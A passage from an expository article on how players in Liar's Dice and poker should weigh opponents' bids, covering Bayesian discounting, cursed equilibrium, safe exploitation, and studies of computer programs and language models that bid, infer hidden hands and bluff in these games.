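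The weight therefore depends on the bid as well as the bidder. Suppose Ben looks 80% of the time, and says "three fours" 19% of the time when he does, as the occasional bluffer would:

| How often he says "three fours" without looking | w | Chance the bid is true | Ana's better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.94 | 55% | Raise |
| 19% | 0.80 | 50% | Raise |
| 60% | 0.56 | 41% | Challenge |

In the middle row, Ben is equally likely to make the bid whether or not he looked, so hearing it doesn't change the 80% chance that he looked. If he usually says "three fours" when he hasn't looked, Ana should trust that bid less than his others. A player who gives all of Ben's bids the same weight will trust his unusual bids too little and his favourites too much.

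The linear rule can't lower a belief below the prior, however low the weight, so it doesn't suit a bidder who says "three fours" mainly when he has no fours.

### Flattening the bid model

Another way to discount is to raise every probability in the bid model to a power β between 0 and 1:

chance after the bid ∝ chance before the bid × (chance of the bid with that hand)^β

Setting the power β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting it to 0 means the bid has no effect. With β = 0.5, "three fours" is 37% likely to be true, close to the 39% from the linear rule with w = 0.5.

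The two methods differ more when the bid model rules a hand out. An honest Ben never bids "three fours" with fewer than two fours, so the model gives those hands a likelihood of zero. Raising zero to any positive power β leaves it at zero, so Ana would remain certain that the bid is true. The linear rule with w = 0.5 gives the bid a 60% chance of being true. This rule limits how much any single bid can persuade a player, so it suits one who worries that the bid has nothing to do with the dice.

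Raising likelihoods to a power works better for repeated evidence. If a second claim only repeats the first, taking the square root of each claim's likelihoods makes the two count as one. In the Coup example, one claim to a role raised the chance of holding it from 20% to 59%. A second such claim would raise it to 89% at full weight, but with the square roots the two claims together leave it at 59%.

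### Doubts that do and don't call for a discount

Ana's 58% already discounts Ben's bid for bluffing, because she assumes he says "three fours" with 10% of the hands that don't support it. If she lowers the 58% because he might be bluffing, she counts the same bluffs twice.

She might also doubt the model itself, which can make her believe him more or less. If she thinks Ben is equally likely to be an occasional bluffer or completely honest, the chance that his bid is true rises to 79%. Her belief falls only if the other possibilities involve more bluffing, or bids less connected to the dice.

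Ganzfried and Sun list several ways a model of an opponent can be wrong. The opponent may have changed strategy, perhaps because he has improved or because he played cautiously at first to set a trap. The sample may be too small, since both his dice and his random choices affect what he appears to do. Or his strategy may not be the type the model assumes.

Small errors do little harm in a small game. Ganzfried and Sun show that if every probability in the model is off by less than δ, a strategy's expected payoff is off by less than M · N · δ, where M is the largest possible payoff and N is the number of choices open to the opponent. In the one-claim game, misjudging Ben's bluff rate by 10 percentage points changes Ana's expected chance of winning by only two points, whether she always challenges or always raises. The bound is much weaker in a large game, where N can be enormous.

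To avoid double counting, Ana needs to discount a later bid only if it relies on earlier bids and she can't work out what its bidder inferred from them.

### The optimizer's curse

Ana can also become too optimistic by choosing which face to bid on. Suppose she uses the bidding to estimate how many fours, fives and sixes there are, and each estimate is right on average. If she picks the face with the highest estimate, it may well be the most common face, but its estimate is also the most likely to be too high.

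*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who choose this way should expect disappointment even if all their estimates are unbiased. In the paper's example, quoted on the reference page *Optimizer's curse*, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. If the three faces were equally common and Ana's estimates had errors with a standard deviation of one die, she would overestimate the total for her chosen face by nearly one die on average.

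The problem is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest, but it lasts longer than Smith and Winkler first thought. For options one unit apart, they originally gave an average disappointment of 0.22. A simulation error had made the figure too low, and their *Correction to* the paper (2007) raises it to 0.54. In terms of dice, the corrected results are:

| Gap between one face's total and the next | Average overestimate for the chosen face | Chance of choosing the commonest face |
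|---|---|---|
| 0 dice | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 die | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 dice | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 dice | 0.07 | 98% |

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that a choice can be good even when the estimate of how well it will turn out is wrong. This matters in Liar's Dice because a bid includes a number as well as a face, so Ana may be right to bid on fives but name one too many.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments, which they call "disciplined skepticism". When the errors are roughly normal, the standard adjustment looks just like the trust-weight rule. Ana multiplies her estimate by w and the number she would expect from the dice alone by 1 − w, where

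w = variance of the true total / (variance of the true total + variance of the error)

For ten unseen dice, the number showing a given face has a mean of 10/6, or 1.67, and a variance of 10 · (1/6) · (5/6), or 1.39. If the error in another player's estimate has a variance of 1, her estimate gets a weight of w = 1.39 / (1.39 + 1), or 0.58, and the mean gets the remaining 0.42. Her estimate of four fives among the unseen dice then falls to 0.58 · 4 + 0.42 · 1.67, or about three.

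A player doesn't need this adjustment if she uses Bayes' rule with an accurate bid model, because her estimates already include the prior. The adjustment is for players who take bids literally and then choose the most promising face.

### Cursed equilibrium

Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the winner is often the one that overestimated its value most. A careful bidder realises that winning would mean the others probably had less encouraging information, and so bids less.

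In *Cursed Equilibrium*, Eyster and Rabin (2005) attribute the winner's curse to "cursed" players, who correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. They measure the size of this mistake with a number χ (chi) from 0 to 1. Cursed players act as if there were a probability χ that the others behave in the same average way whatever information they have. In a χ-cursed equilibrium, everyone plays a best response to these beliefs.

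Eyster and Rabin show that on seeing an action, a cursed player ends up with

belief = (1 − χ) × (correct posterior) + χ × prior

This is the trust-weight rule with w = 1 − χ. If Ana is cursed with χ = 0.5, she puts the chance that Ben's opening bid of "three fours" is true at 39%, even if she knows that he opens with it 19% of the time.

Whether 39% is a mistake depends on Ben. If half of his "three fours" bids come from rounds when he didn't look at his dice, 39% is exactly right. If he always looks, the correct figure is 58%, and a cursed Ana challenges, which wins 42% of the time, when she could have made a raise that is true 52% of the time. If he never looks, a fully cursed player makes no mistake. Eyster and Rabin prove more generally that an equilibrium in which nobody's action depends on private information remains an equilibrium however cursed the players are.

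Being cursed means giving too little weight to what other players' actions reveal, which is different from being suspicious. In one of Eyster and Rabin's examples, a seller who knows whether a car is any good offers it for $1,000. A bad car is worth nothing. A good one is worth $3,000 to the buyer but $2,000 to the seller, who would therefore never sell it for $1,000. Half of all cars are good, so a cursed buyer values the car at $1,500χ and buys it if χ is above 2/3. She loses money because she doesn't fully account for the fact that only a bad car would be offered at that price. In Liar's Dice, a player who ignores a bid may challenge too often or too rarely, depending on what she should have inferred from it.

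### Bids heard and bids imagined

Eyster and Rabin suspect that people are less likely to overlook the information in an action they have observed. In *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, Cohen and Li (2022) build a model around this idea. Their players learn from what others have done, but when they imagine what others might do, they forget that those actions would depend on private information.

They illustrate the difference with a trade that is good for one player exactly when it is bad for the other. When both decide at once, the second player may agree because he doesn't consider what the first player's agreement would mean. When he hears the first player agree first, he works out that the trade must be bad for him and refuses. Ordinary cursed equilibrium predicts the same trade in both cases.

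Liar's Dice players hear the bids, so this model predicts that Ana will learn from "three fours" but make mistakes when she looks ahead. Suppose she holds four threes and is thinking of raising to "seven threes", which is false 78% of the time. Suppose also that Cleo challenges only when she has no threes, which is 40% of the time. If Ana treats these events as independent, she puts the chance of losing a die to Cleo's challenge at 31%. But the bid is more likely to be false when Cleo has no threes, so the real chance is 39%.

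Assuming that players know how often others take each action is in tension with assuming that they keep making the same harmful mistake. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) therefore drops the assumption that players predict each other's behaviour correctly, and keeps only their mistake in drawing conclusions from that behaviour.

In their example, conditions are good three times in four. The first player sees the conditions and enters only if they are good. The second player can't see them. If she enters, she gains 1 when the first player also enters. When the first player stays out, she loses 1 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Since the first player stays out only in bad conditions, her average payoff from entering is (3/4) · 1 − (1/4) · 5 = −1/2. A cursed player thinks the first player's decision to stay out has nothing to do with the conditions. She expects to lose only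 2 on average when she enters alone, so she calculates her average payoff as (3/4) · 1 − (1/4) · 2 = +1/4.

A level-1 player might make the same error, because she assumes the first player is a level-0 player who ignores private information, so she can't infer anything from that player's actions. At level 2, she would expect the first player to respond to the conditions and would stay out. A cursed player goes in no matter how many steps she reasons, because she repeats the error at each step.

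### What it costs to believe or doubt

The one-claim game shows what is at stake when Ana gets the discount wrong. Ben has the dice for his strong claim one time in three, and a raise wins 40% of the time for Ana. The worst mistakes are to believe a Ben who always bluffs and to doubt one who never does:

| Ben | Ana's mistake | Wins after a claim | Wins with the best reply | Cost per claim | Cost per round |
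|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always bluffs | Always believes him | 40% | 67% | 27 points | 27 points |
| Never bluffs | Always doubts him | 0% | 40% | 40 points | 13 points |

Doubting an honest player does more harm after any one claim than believing a constant bluffer. But believing the bluffer does about twice as much harm over a whole session, because he makes the claim in every round and an honest player makes it in only a third of them.

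Suppose Ana is sure that Ben is one of these two extremes. After hearing the claim, she should challenge if she thinks there is more than a 60% chance that he is the bluffer. Counting an honest claim as sincere in the linear rule, this means she should challenge if w is below 0.4. The bluffer makes the claim three times as often, so hearing it should lower w. For example, a one-in-three chance that Ben is the bluffer before the claim becomes 60% after it.

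Setting w to zero is less cautious than it seems, because it makes Ana far more suspicious than she would be if she expected Ben to play well. Based on the dice alone, his claim is false two times in three, whereas in equilibrium 40% of claims are false. If Ana ignores the claim, she will therefore challenge every time. This wins her 47% of rounds against an honest Ben, while the equilibrium strategy would guarantee her 53%.

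The right discount also depends on the penalties. Suppose a player who challenges wrongly loses two dice, while every other loss is still one die. If f is the chance that the claim is false, challenging now gains Ana f − 2(1 − f) dice on average, compared with 0.4 − 0.6, or −0.2, for raising. She should challenge only if f is above 60%, up from 40% under the ordinary rules. For challenging to be worthwhile, Ben would have to bluff with more than three-quarters of his weak hands, up from a third.

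### Learning how often Ben bluffs

Over several rounds, Ana can replace her guess about Ben's bluff rate with an estimate. A convenient starting point is a Beta distribution, which works like an imaginary record of earlier weak hands. If the record has α bluffs and β honest bids, her estimate after some real rounds is

(α + bluffs seen) / (α + β + weak hands seen)

Suppose she starts with α = 1 and β = 3, an estimate of 25%. If Ben then bluffs with six of his next ten weak hands, the estimate becomes 7/14, or 50%. The observed rate of 60% gets a weight of 10/14, and her original estimate gets the remaining 4/14. The weight on the observed rate is another trust weight, but it increases as she sees more of his weak hands.

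At 50%, Ana should challenge, because the cut-off in the one-claim game is a third. The 10% chance that Ben's true rate is below the cut-off doesn't call for a further discount. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy's expected payoff against a range of possible opponents is the same as its payoff against their average, so Ana needs only the average for the next round. The spread matters if she is deciding whether to use a few rounds to learn more.

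### Bids that nobody checks

The formula counts all of Ben's weak hands, including those he played honestly. In ordinary Liar's Dice, Ana can count them because everyone shows their dice at the end of the round. But she has to check all of Ben's bids against his dice, which is harder than remembering only the bids that somebody challenged.

Challenged claims are a biased sample, because players tend to challenge bids that look false from their own dice. Suppose 40% of Ben's claims are false, and the other players challenge 60% of his false claims and 30% of his true ones. Then 57% of his challenged claims will be false. If Ana uses this figure, she will think Ben bluffs more than he does.

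Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, gives the general formula for poker, where players often see each other's cards only if nobody folds:

frequency in the sample = true frequency × (chance of seeing the cards after this action / average chance of seeing them)

In the Liar's Dice example, the fraction is 0.60/0.42, or 1.43, which raises 40% to 57%. Guo proves that more data can leave a player worse off by making them more confident of the wrong figure. In the extreme case, folding always hides the cards, so a player who looks only at revealed hands will conclude that nobody ever folds.

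The same would happen in a one-claim game where Ben showed his dice only after a challenge. Ana would never see the weak hands he bid modestly on. Every weak hand she saw would be a bluff, so her estimate would climb towards 100%.

She could instead count how often Ben makes the strong claim. If he always makes it with good dice, he makes it in 1/3 + 2b/3 of all rounds, where b is the fraction of weak hands on which he bluffs. If he makes it in half of all rounds, he must be bluffing with a quarter of his weak hands. A third of his claims are then false, so she should raise.

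But suppose Ben can also hold back with good dice, and tosses a coin to decide whether to make the claim. He will still make it in half of all rounds, but two-thirds of his claims will be false, so she should challenge. Guo calls such opponents public twins, because their visible actions are equally frequent and they can be told apart only by their hidden hands.

To tell the twins apart, Ana has to challenge some claims at random. She can do this without lowering her guaranteed 53%, because she already challenges half of them under her equilibrium strategy. Challenging 65% would lower the guarantee by two points, and challenging all of them would lower it by 6.7 points.

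Guo defines a player's safe observation capacity as the highest rate at which she can reach the decision she wants to observe for a given worst-case loss. The number of hands she needs is roughly inversely proportional to how often she sees the relevant cards, and halving her margin of error takes about four times as many hands. In Guo's poker tests with a million hands, safe probing raised a program's guaranteed gain from 0.485 to 0.692 against an opponent who folded too often on the last betting round.

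### Models that converge on the truth

An unbiased sample is not enough if the model can't represent what Ben does. Considering only a short list of strategies can lead to false certainty, so Ganzfried searches all strategies for the one that best fits the prior and the record. The search uses the rules of the game to work out which hidden hands could have produced each observation.

He tested this method on Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one-dollar bets, against 100 randomly generated opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, it was winning 57.3 cents a hand, close to the 57.6 cents available to a player who knew the opponent's strategy. Methods that considered ten sampled strategies won between 53.7 and 55.7 cents. The best equilibrium strategy for each opponent averaged only 17.3 cents, so even a crude model of these opponents won much more than equilibrium play.

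Ganzfried's method is certain to converge on the opponent's true strategy only if that strategy stays fixed and the player keeps making moves that reveal it. A player who always chooses the best response to the current model may not make those moves. Vexbot, for example, kept folding and so saw no more of its opponent's cards.

### How far to depart from equilibrium

A player who acts on a model also becomes easier to exploit. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured this in two-player Texas hold'em. They built models of seven programs from their play, calculated a best response to each model, and tried every response against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium one. One of the seven was a weak program called A60. The units are thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750:

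| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | +582 | +78 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | +93 | +56 |

The best response beat A60 by a huge margin and lost to every other opponent, in one case by 701. Most of the other best responses showed the same pattern on a smaller scale.

The strategy in the middle row, a restricted Nash response, is Johanson and colleagues' solution. It is an equilibrium strategy for an altered game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do whatever hurts the player most. It is an ordinary equilibrium strategy if p is 0 and a best response to the model if p is 1. So p works like a trust weight, except that the remaining weight goes to the worst case instead of the prior. Johanson and colleagues prove that no other strategy with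 the same worst-case loss does better against the model.

In their poker tests, giving up a little of the gain against the model removed most of the risk. The one-claim game is too simple to allow such a favorable trade-off. If Ana's model is that Ben always bluffs, she plays her equilibrium strategy when p is below 1/3 and challenges every claim when p is above 1/3. She can choose a challenge rate between these two, but each extra point she gains against a constant bluffer adds half a point to what she could lose against an honest player.

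Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, define safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still expecting at least the value of the game, which an equilibrium strategy guarantees. They point out that in large games players know the equilibrium only approximately. Other researchers allow a small loss, and call a strategy ε-safe if its expected payoff is never more than ε below the value of the game.

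In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) turn this allowance into a budget. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action in broadly similar situations. It ignores any gap from equilibrium until it is confident that the gap is more than 10 percentage points. It then assumes the smallest gap consistent with the evidence, calculates restricted responses for several values of p, and works out how much a perfect opponent could win against each. It plays a response only if that amount is within the budget.

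The safety check doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can make the program miss a profit but can't make it exceed the budget. In 36,000 test hands of Liar's Dice and two versions of Leduc hold'em, the program never exceeded its budget by more than the stated tolerance. In Liar's Dice, it gained 5.8 times as much as a program that waited for proof that exploiting the opponent would be profitable before fully committing to it. A simpler method, which mixed whole games of best-response play with whole games of equilibrium play, exceeded the budget by a factor of 4.4 to 14 in the three games.

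Ganzfried and Sun think it is too conservative to prepare for an opponent who does the worst thing possible whenever he departs from the model. If Ana has good evidence about Ben, they would rather consider how she does against players who differ slightly from the one she expects. That makes sense if she is worried about small errors in her counting, but it protects her less if Ben has been bidding honestly to set her up for a bluff.

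These guarantees all apply to two-player games. For games with any number of players, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a "safe equilibrium", in which each opponent behaves rationally with a set probability and could do anything the rest of the time. He proves that such an equilibrium always exists but that finding one is computationally hard.

This kind of caution also requires a lot of evidence. Suppose Ana applies Li and Huang's 10-point margin to Ben's bluffing in the one-claim game, where the equilibrium rate is a third. She uses an ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is narrower than theirs. If Ben bluffs with 60% of his weak hands, she can expect to confirm that he exceeds the margin after about 35 weak hands, or about 50 rounds. If he bluffs with 45%, she will need more than 3,400 weak hands, and until then she will keep playing as if he made no mistakes.

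## What happened when computer players read bids

Li and Huang's program ignores an opponent's habits until it has strong evidence of them. The first of Boros and Kallós's Perudo programs to read bids made the opposite mistake, taking every bid at face value.

### Perudo programs and human bluffers

Boros and Kallós began with a basic program that used only expected values. It calculated the expected number of dice showing the face in the last bid and allowed a tolerance, a margin above that number. With 3.7 expected fours and a tolerance of one, it would raise "three fours", answer "four fours" by switching to a bid on ones, and challenge "five fours".

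The extended program also recorded the dice that each opening bid implied. It won about six times as many rounds as the basic program in the 100,000-round test. The basic program challenged about half as often as its opponent, and almost half of its challenges failed. The extended program's successful challenges far outnumbered its failed ones.

A third program, which Boros and Kallós call "foreseeing", drew inferences from later bids too. They seated it with four copies of the basic program. When the seating stayed fixed, the copy that bid just before the foreseeing program won least often of the four, and the copy just after it won most often. With random seating, the copies did about equally well. Boros and Kallós explain that the foreseeing program timed its challenges well, and a player can challenge only the previous bidder.

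None of the basic copies bluffed on purpose, but the three volunteers who played 15 rounds against the programs did. The programs won almost every round at first, then the results evened out, and eventually the volunteers won most rounds. All three had worked out how the programs chose their bids, and they bluffed because the programs treated their bids as truthful. The inference rule that Boros and Kallós print does not account for a player's past bluffs, so the same bluffs could keep working.

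Boros and Kallós then wrote a program that bluffed. It sometimes bids on the face it has fewest of, or names its most common face but claims fewer dice than it holds. It occasionally makes a random but plausible bid. It also infers dice from its opponent's bids but treats these inferences as uncertain, which amounts to a trust weight below 1.

The new program beat all three older programs over 100,000 rounds against each. It won most often against the foreseeing program, which read bids most closely and so was the easiest to deceive. It won least often against the basic program, which drew no inferences from bids and so couldn't be misled by them. The test doesn't separate the benefit of bluffing from the benefit of doubting other players' bids. But the older programs had no bluffing strategy, so doubting their bids helped little, and most of the new program's advantage probably came from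 its own bluffs.

The bluffing program won 23 of the 45 listed results against three people of average skill. It won nine of 15 against each of two players and five of 15 against the third. With so few results, its true win rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 66%. Boros and Kallós judge that it plays about as well as a typical person, but they couldn't tell how well the players had learned its habits, and earlier programs failed because players learned theirs. The program also works against only one opponent, so it never faced a bluff that a third player had believed and passed on.

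### Adjusting to a neighbour's record

A player who can't tell which bids are bluffs can still remember who has bluffed before, and Burcsi and Nagy simulated players who do this. Each player compares challenging with raising as usual, then adjusts for past challenges. If her last challenge against the previous bidder succeeded, she becomes more willing to challenge him again, by a random amount up to a limit s. If the next player's last challenge failed, she becomes more willing to raise, by a random amount up to a limit t. With t = 0.1, she would sometimes raise even when a challenge looked up to 10 percentage points better.

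Burcsi and Nagy gave the same starting score to about a hundred computer players, each with a different combination of s and t. They drew players for each game with probability proportional to their scores, and the winner gained a point. After 300 games, t seemed to matter more than s, whether there were two, three or eight players in a game. They suggest that a small t of about 0.1 may be an advantage, meaning that players should raise slightly more boldly.

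The evidence for this is thin. Three hundred games provide only about three wins per combination, and an early winner gets more chances to win again. Burcsi and Nagy looked more closely at values of t below 0.2 and saw no obvious pattern. The formula they print also contradicts their description, because both adjustments have the wrong sign. If the simulation followed the formula, players who caught a bluffer became less likely to challenge that bluffer next time, and a positive t made players more cautious about raising.

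In either case, the adjustments depend only on who made the bid. The simulated players might trust Ben less after catching him, but they would learn nothing from his bid of "seven fives" about how many fives he has.

### Solly, a program for Liar's Poker

In *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025), a program called Solly learned how to respond to bids by playing billions of hands of Liar's Poker against itself. This game has the same structure as Liar's Dice, but players hold strings of digits instead of dice and bid on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined. A round continues until every other player has challenged the bid, and the bidder may then raise it once, called a rebid, before the round ends. The bidder collects one dollar from each opponent if the final bid is true and pays each of them one dollar if it is false.

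In most of the tests, each player had three digits from 1 to 3, so an unseen digit matched a bid one time in three, as in Liar's Dice with wild ones. Solly uses a neural network that takes Solly's digits and all the bids and challenges so far, and gives a probability for each possible move. It does not explicitly estimate anyone's hand.

The human opponents were seven experts who had played for high stakes on Wall Street in the 1980s and 1990s. Solly also played two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3:

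| Opponent | Digits each | Hands | Solly's wins | Solly's gain per 100 hands | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 3 | 100 | 48% | −$4 | $10 |
| One expert | 5 | 100 | 55% | +$10 | $10 |
| Two experts | 3 | 100 | 54% | +$17 | $15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1,000 | 60% | +$19 | $3 |
| o3 | 3 | 1,000 | 55% | +$9 | $3 |
| A program trained to exploit Solly | 3 | 1,000 | 44% | −$12 | $3 |

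None of the results against people is much more than one standard error from zero. They are consistent with Solly playing as well as the experts, but 100 hands are too few to rule out a difference of $10 per 100 hands in either direction. The results against the language models are much more certain. The last row shows that Solly still has habits that an opponent could exploit, and it can't change them during a match.

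In the three-player games, Solly rebid in about a third of hands, while each human expert did so in about 8%. A rebid can suggest that the first bid was a bluff, or let a player with a weak hand switch to a digit that the others are less willing to challenge. The experts had long thought that good play involved less rebidding.

### Language models that assume honesty

GPT-4.1 and o3 chose their bids deterministically from the odds on the unseen digits, and they generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. One might expect such players to let too many false bids pass. Yet when they challenged Solly's bids, they were usually wrong, as the breakdown of how each side won shows:

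| Opponent, two players with three digits each | Hands that ended with a challenge to Solly's bid | Share of those bids that were true |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 65% |
| o3 | 60% | 65% |
| Experts | 40% | 51% |

Dewey and colleagues suspect that the models bid only when they thought the bid was more than 50% likely to be true. That would explain the pattern, because such a player challenges whenever no raise meets that cut-off, even if the best raise has a better chance than the challenge. A player who assumes that other players bid honestly can still challenge too often by using this cut-off.

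Assuming that bids are sincere can also be profitable. In a preliminary test, Dewey and colleagues put Solly at a table with two copies of o3. The copy that played just before Solly won $15 per 100 hands. It was answering bids from the other o3, which depended closely on that copy's digits, so treating them as sincere was correct. The other copy, which was answering bids from Solly, a player that bluffs, lost $12, and Solly lost $3. Dewey and colleagues think people would soon notice how much the models' bids reveal and beat them easily. When they inspected o3's reasoning, they found no attempt to track an opponent's past play or to bluff now to gain in later hands.

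Dewey and colleagues later tested more recent models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, over 200 hands each. Unaided, all of them lost money to Solly, although models with more reasoning generally did better. When Solly's own probabilities for each move were added to the prompt, most of the models improved. Some finished ahead of Solly, which would not be expected if they had only copied it. GPT-5.4's reasoning also became shorter, falling from an average of 4,049 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per decision to 932.

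*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), which compares language models with a strong poker program, reports similarly predictable play. Before the shared cards appeared, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost all the rest. An opponent who noticed this could infer that a reraise meant a very strong hand. The models also didn't seem to consider the range of hands that they and their opponents could hold, which a player must do before applying Bayes' rule to a bet.

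### Starting from equilibrium or from the opponent

In *SAGE*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what kind of help a language model needs in Liar's Dice. They used DeepSeek v4 flash with its thinking mode off. Two players each started with two three-sided dice. Ones were wild, and the game ended when one player ran out of dice. The winner scored +1 and the loser −1.

The model played 60 games against each of six opponents. Four were language models instructed to play as a bluffer, an honest bidder, an eager challenger and a reluctant challenger. The fifth moved at random, and the sixth followed an approximate equilibrium strategy that Chen and colleagues had computed by regret minimization.

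The model could receive an equilibrium guide, which listed how often the computed strategy would make each legal move in the current position, and a running estimate of which of the six styles the opponent was using. The full method, SAGE, combined the two and used similar past positions to remind the model of possibilities it might have overlooked.

| Player | Wins in 360 games | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
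| Language model alone | 219 | +0.217 |
| Language model with opponent estimates | 216 | +0.200 |
| Language model with equilibrium guide | 251 | +0.394 |
| Full SAGE | 269 | +0.494 |
| Equilibrium strategy, no language model | 246 | +0.367 |

Treating the games as independent gives each payoff a standard error of about 0.05. The equilibrium guide clearly helped, and the opponent estimates alone made no detectable difference. SAGE's lead of 0.10 over the model with the guide could be chance. Removing the guide from SAGE lowered its payoff by 0.222 per game, compared with 0.061 for removing the opponent estimates and 0.078 for removing the reminders.

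These results favour starting from equilibrium and adjusting for the opponent over starting from a guess about the opponent. In one game, for example, SAGE's equilibrium guide gave "three threes" a probability of 31% and "two threes" 29%, so SAGE needed its estimate of the opponent only to choose between two nearly equal options. It was 92.5% sure that the opponent was reluctant to challenge, and its own dice already made "two threes" true, so it chose the lower bid and left the opponent room to raise. The opponent raised to "three ones", and SAGE challenged and won.

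The opponent estimates may have done little on their own because they were often wrong. SAGE consistently misclassified the reluctant challenger as a random player and never reached a clear classification of the eager one. In Goofspiel, a card game with simultaneous bids, it identified every style within ten rounds. The opponent estimates alone raised the model's payoff in that game from 1.44 to 2.05, while the equilibrium guide alone left it almost unchanged at 1.41. Whether it is better to start with opponent estimates or the equilibrium guide therefore depends partly on how easy the opponent is to recognise.

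SAGE did not improve on the equilibrium strategy in every test of Liar's Dice. It won 26 of 60 games against that strategy, but 60 games are too few to show which was better. In another test, the opponent bluffed at first, then became reluctant to challenge. The equilibrium strategy won 61 of 80 games, SAGE 57 and the model alone 41. An equilibrium strategy doesn't estimate the opponent's style, so it has no estimate to become outdated when that style changes.

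The guide also recommends moves rather than beliefs about hidden dice, so the model could have played better by copying those moves without learning anything more from the bids. Researchers have to ask language models what they believe to find out whether they learn from such evidence.

### Card odds and betting evidence

In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain collected 1,084 statements of Llama-3.1-70B's beliefs about its opponent's hand in two-player poker. They compared each statement with two calculations. One used only the visible cards, like the binomial odds in Liar's Dice. The other also used the opponent's betting, like a posterior that takes a bid into account.

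The model's beliefs were closer to the card odds than to the posterior. The difference between the two distances was small but statistically significant, at 0.014 (95% confidence interval 0.011 to 0.017) on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also gave the weakest class of hands a 17% probability, when the correct figure was 66%.

A higher trust weight wouldn't help here, even though the model ended up too close to the prior. The model changed its beliefs after bets by three to six times as much as it should have, but the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. It reacted strongly to evidence without distinguishing strong evidence from weak. In the Liar's Dice example, this would be like Ana revising her odds on Ben's fours by about the same amount after any bid he made.

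A language model may have more information than it states. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in several games, including three-player poker with a deck of 20 cards. They trained a simple linear model, called a probe, to predict an opponent's card from the language model's internal activity just before it chose a move. The probe predicted the card more accurately than the language model did when asked directly. This shows that the activity contains useful information, though the probe was trained on examples labelled with the right answers, which the language model didn't have.

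The language models also made poor use of their internal estimates. Sobotka and colleagues calculate that choosing the best move given the probe's estimates would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing the estimates into the prompt influenced the models' moves more than leaving them implicit, but it didn't consistently raise payoffs. The internal estimates also gave too much weight to the first and most recent observations, and moved further from Bayes' rule as a game went on. A Liar's Dice player with the same bias would give too much weight to the opening bid and the latest raise.

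A study of GPT-5.4 suggests that inferring an opponent's beliefs is harder than acting on them. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a repeated game of hide-and-seek in which a hider chooses one of two options and a seeker tries to choose the same one. GPT-5.4 played against programs that reasoned to a known depth about the other player, so the researchers knew the programs' beliefs at every turn. When GPT-5.4 had to rely on the history of play, it chose the best option in 67% of 54 decisions. When it was told what the opponent believed, the figure rose to 96%.

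Asking GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's beliefs before predicting its move did not reliably improve the prediction. The game in that test had no hidden dice, and the only uncertainty was about the opponent's next move. In Liar's Dice, a model would also have to infer the hidden dice.

### Prompting for more levels

In *K-Level Reasoning*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to improve language models' predictions by building level-k reasoning into the prompts. They first prompt the model to choose for each opponent as if that opponent were not anticipating anyone. They then give the model these choices and prompt it to respond, and they can repeat the process to reach higher levels. Most of the tests used GPT-4 with one round of anticipation.

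In a five-player game where each player tries to guess 80% of the average guess, GPT-4 won 65% of rounds with this method, compared with 16% with a plain prompt and 40% when prompted to predict the others' choices first. In a negotiation game where each player privately valued the items differently, the method's win rate was 59%, compared with 54% for the prediction prompt. With two rounds of anticipation, the model's guesses in the averaging game corresponded to a reasoning depth of 1.89 steps, up from 0.25.

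These tests contain no bluffing. The method's biggest success came in a guessing game where extra steps of reasoning lead towards equilibrium, whereas in the one-claim game they cycle.

### How often language models bluff

To use Bayes' rule against a language model, a player needs to know how often it bluffs. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (*Quantal Response Equilibrium as a Measure of Strategic Sophistication*, 2026) measured this in a game close to Liar's Dice. Each player gets a private number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high a claim must be before challenging it. An unchallenged bluff earns two points more than the number claimed. A caught bluffer loses four points, and a player who challenges an honest claim loses two.

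Across seven models, the average bluff rate with numbers from 1 to 3 fell from about 52% to 35% over ten rounds. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compare this with a target of 34%, which they call an approximate equilibrium. The models' convergence on 34% doesn't show that they had found an equilibrium. In the approximate solution, players bluff by claiming a six and always challenge claims of five or six, so every bluff would fail and players would have no reason to bluff.

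Individual models also differed widely from the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed with 73% of its low numbers and GPT-4o-mini with 11%. DeepSeek V3 bluffed with 52%, and its successor, V3.2, with 29%. The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. In games against itself, Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 59% of the time when the prompt presented the game as a story, but never when Pechon-Elkins and Chun used a formal or minimal description instead. An opponent who had learned to challenge its claims in the story version would have lost two points with every challenge in the others.

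## How people judge claims and how many steps they take

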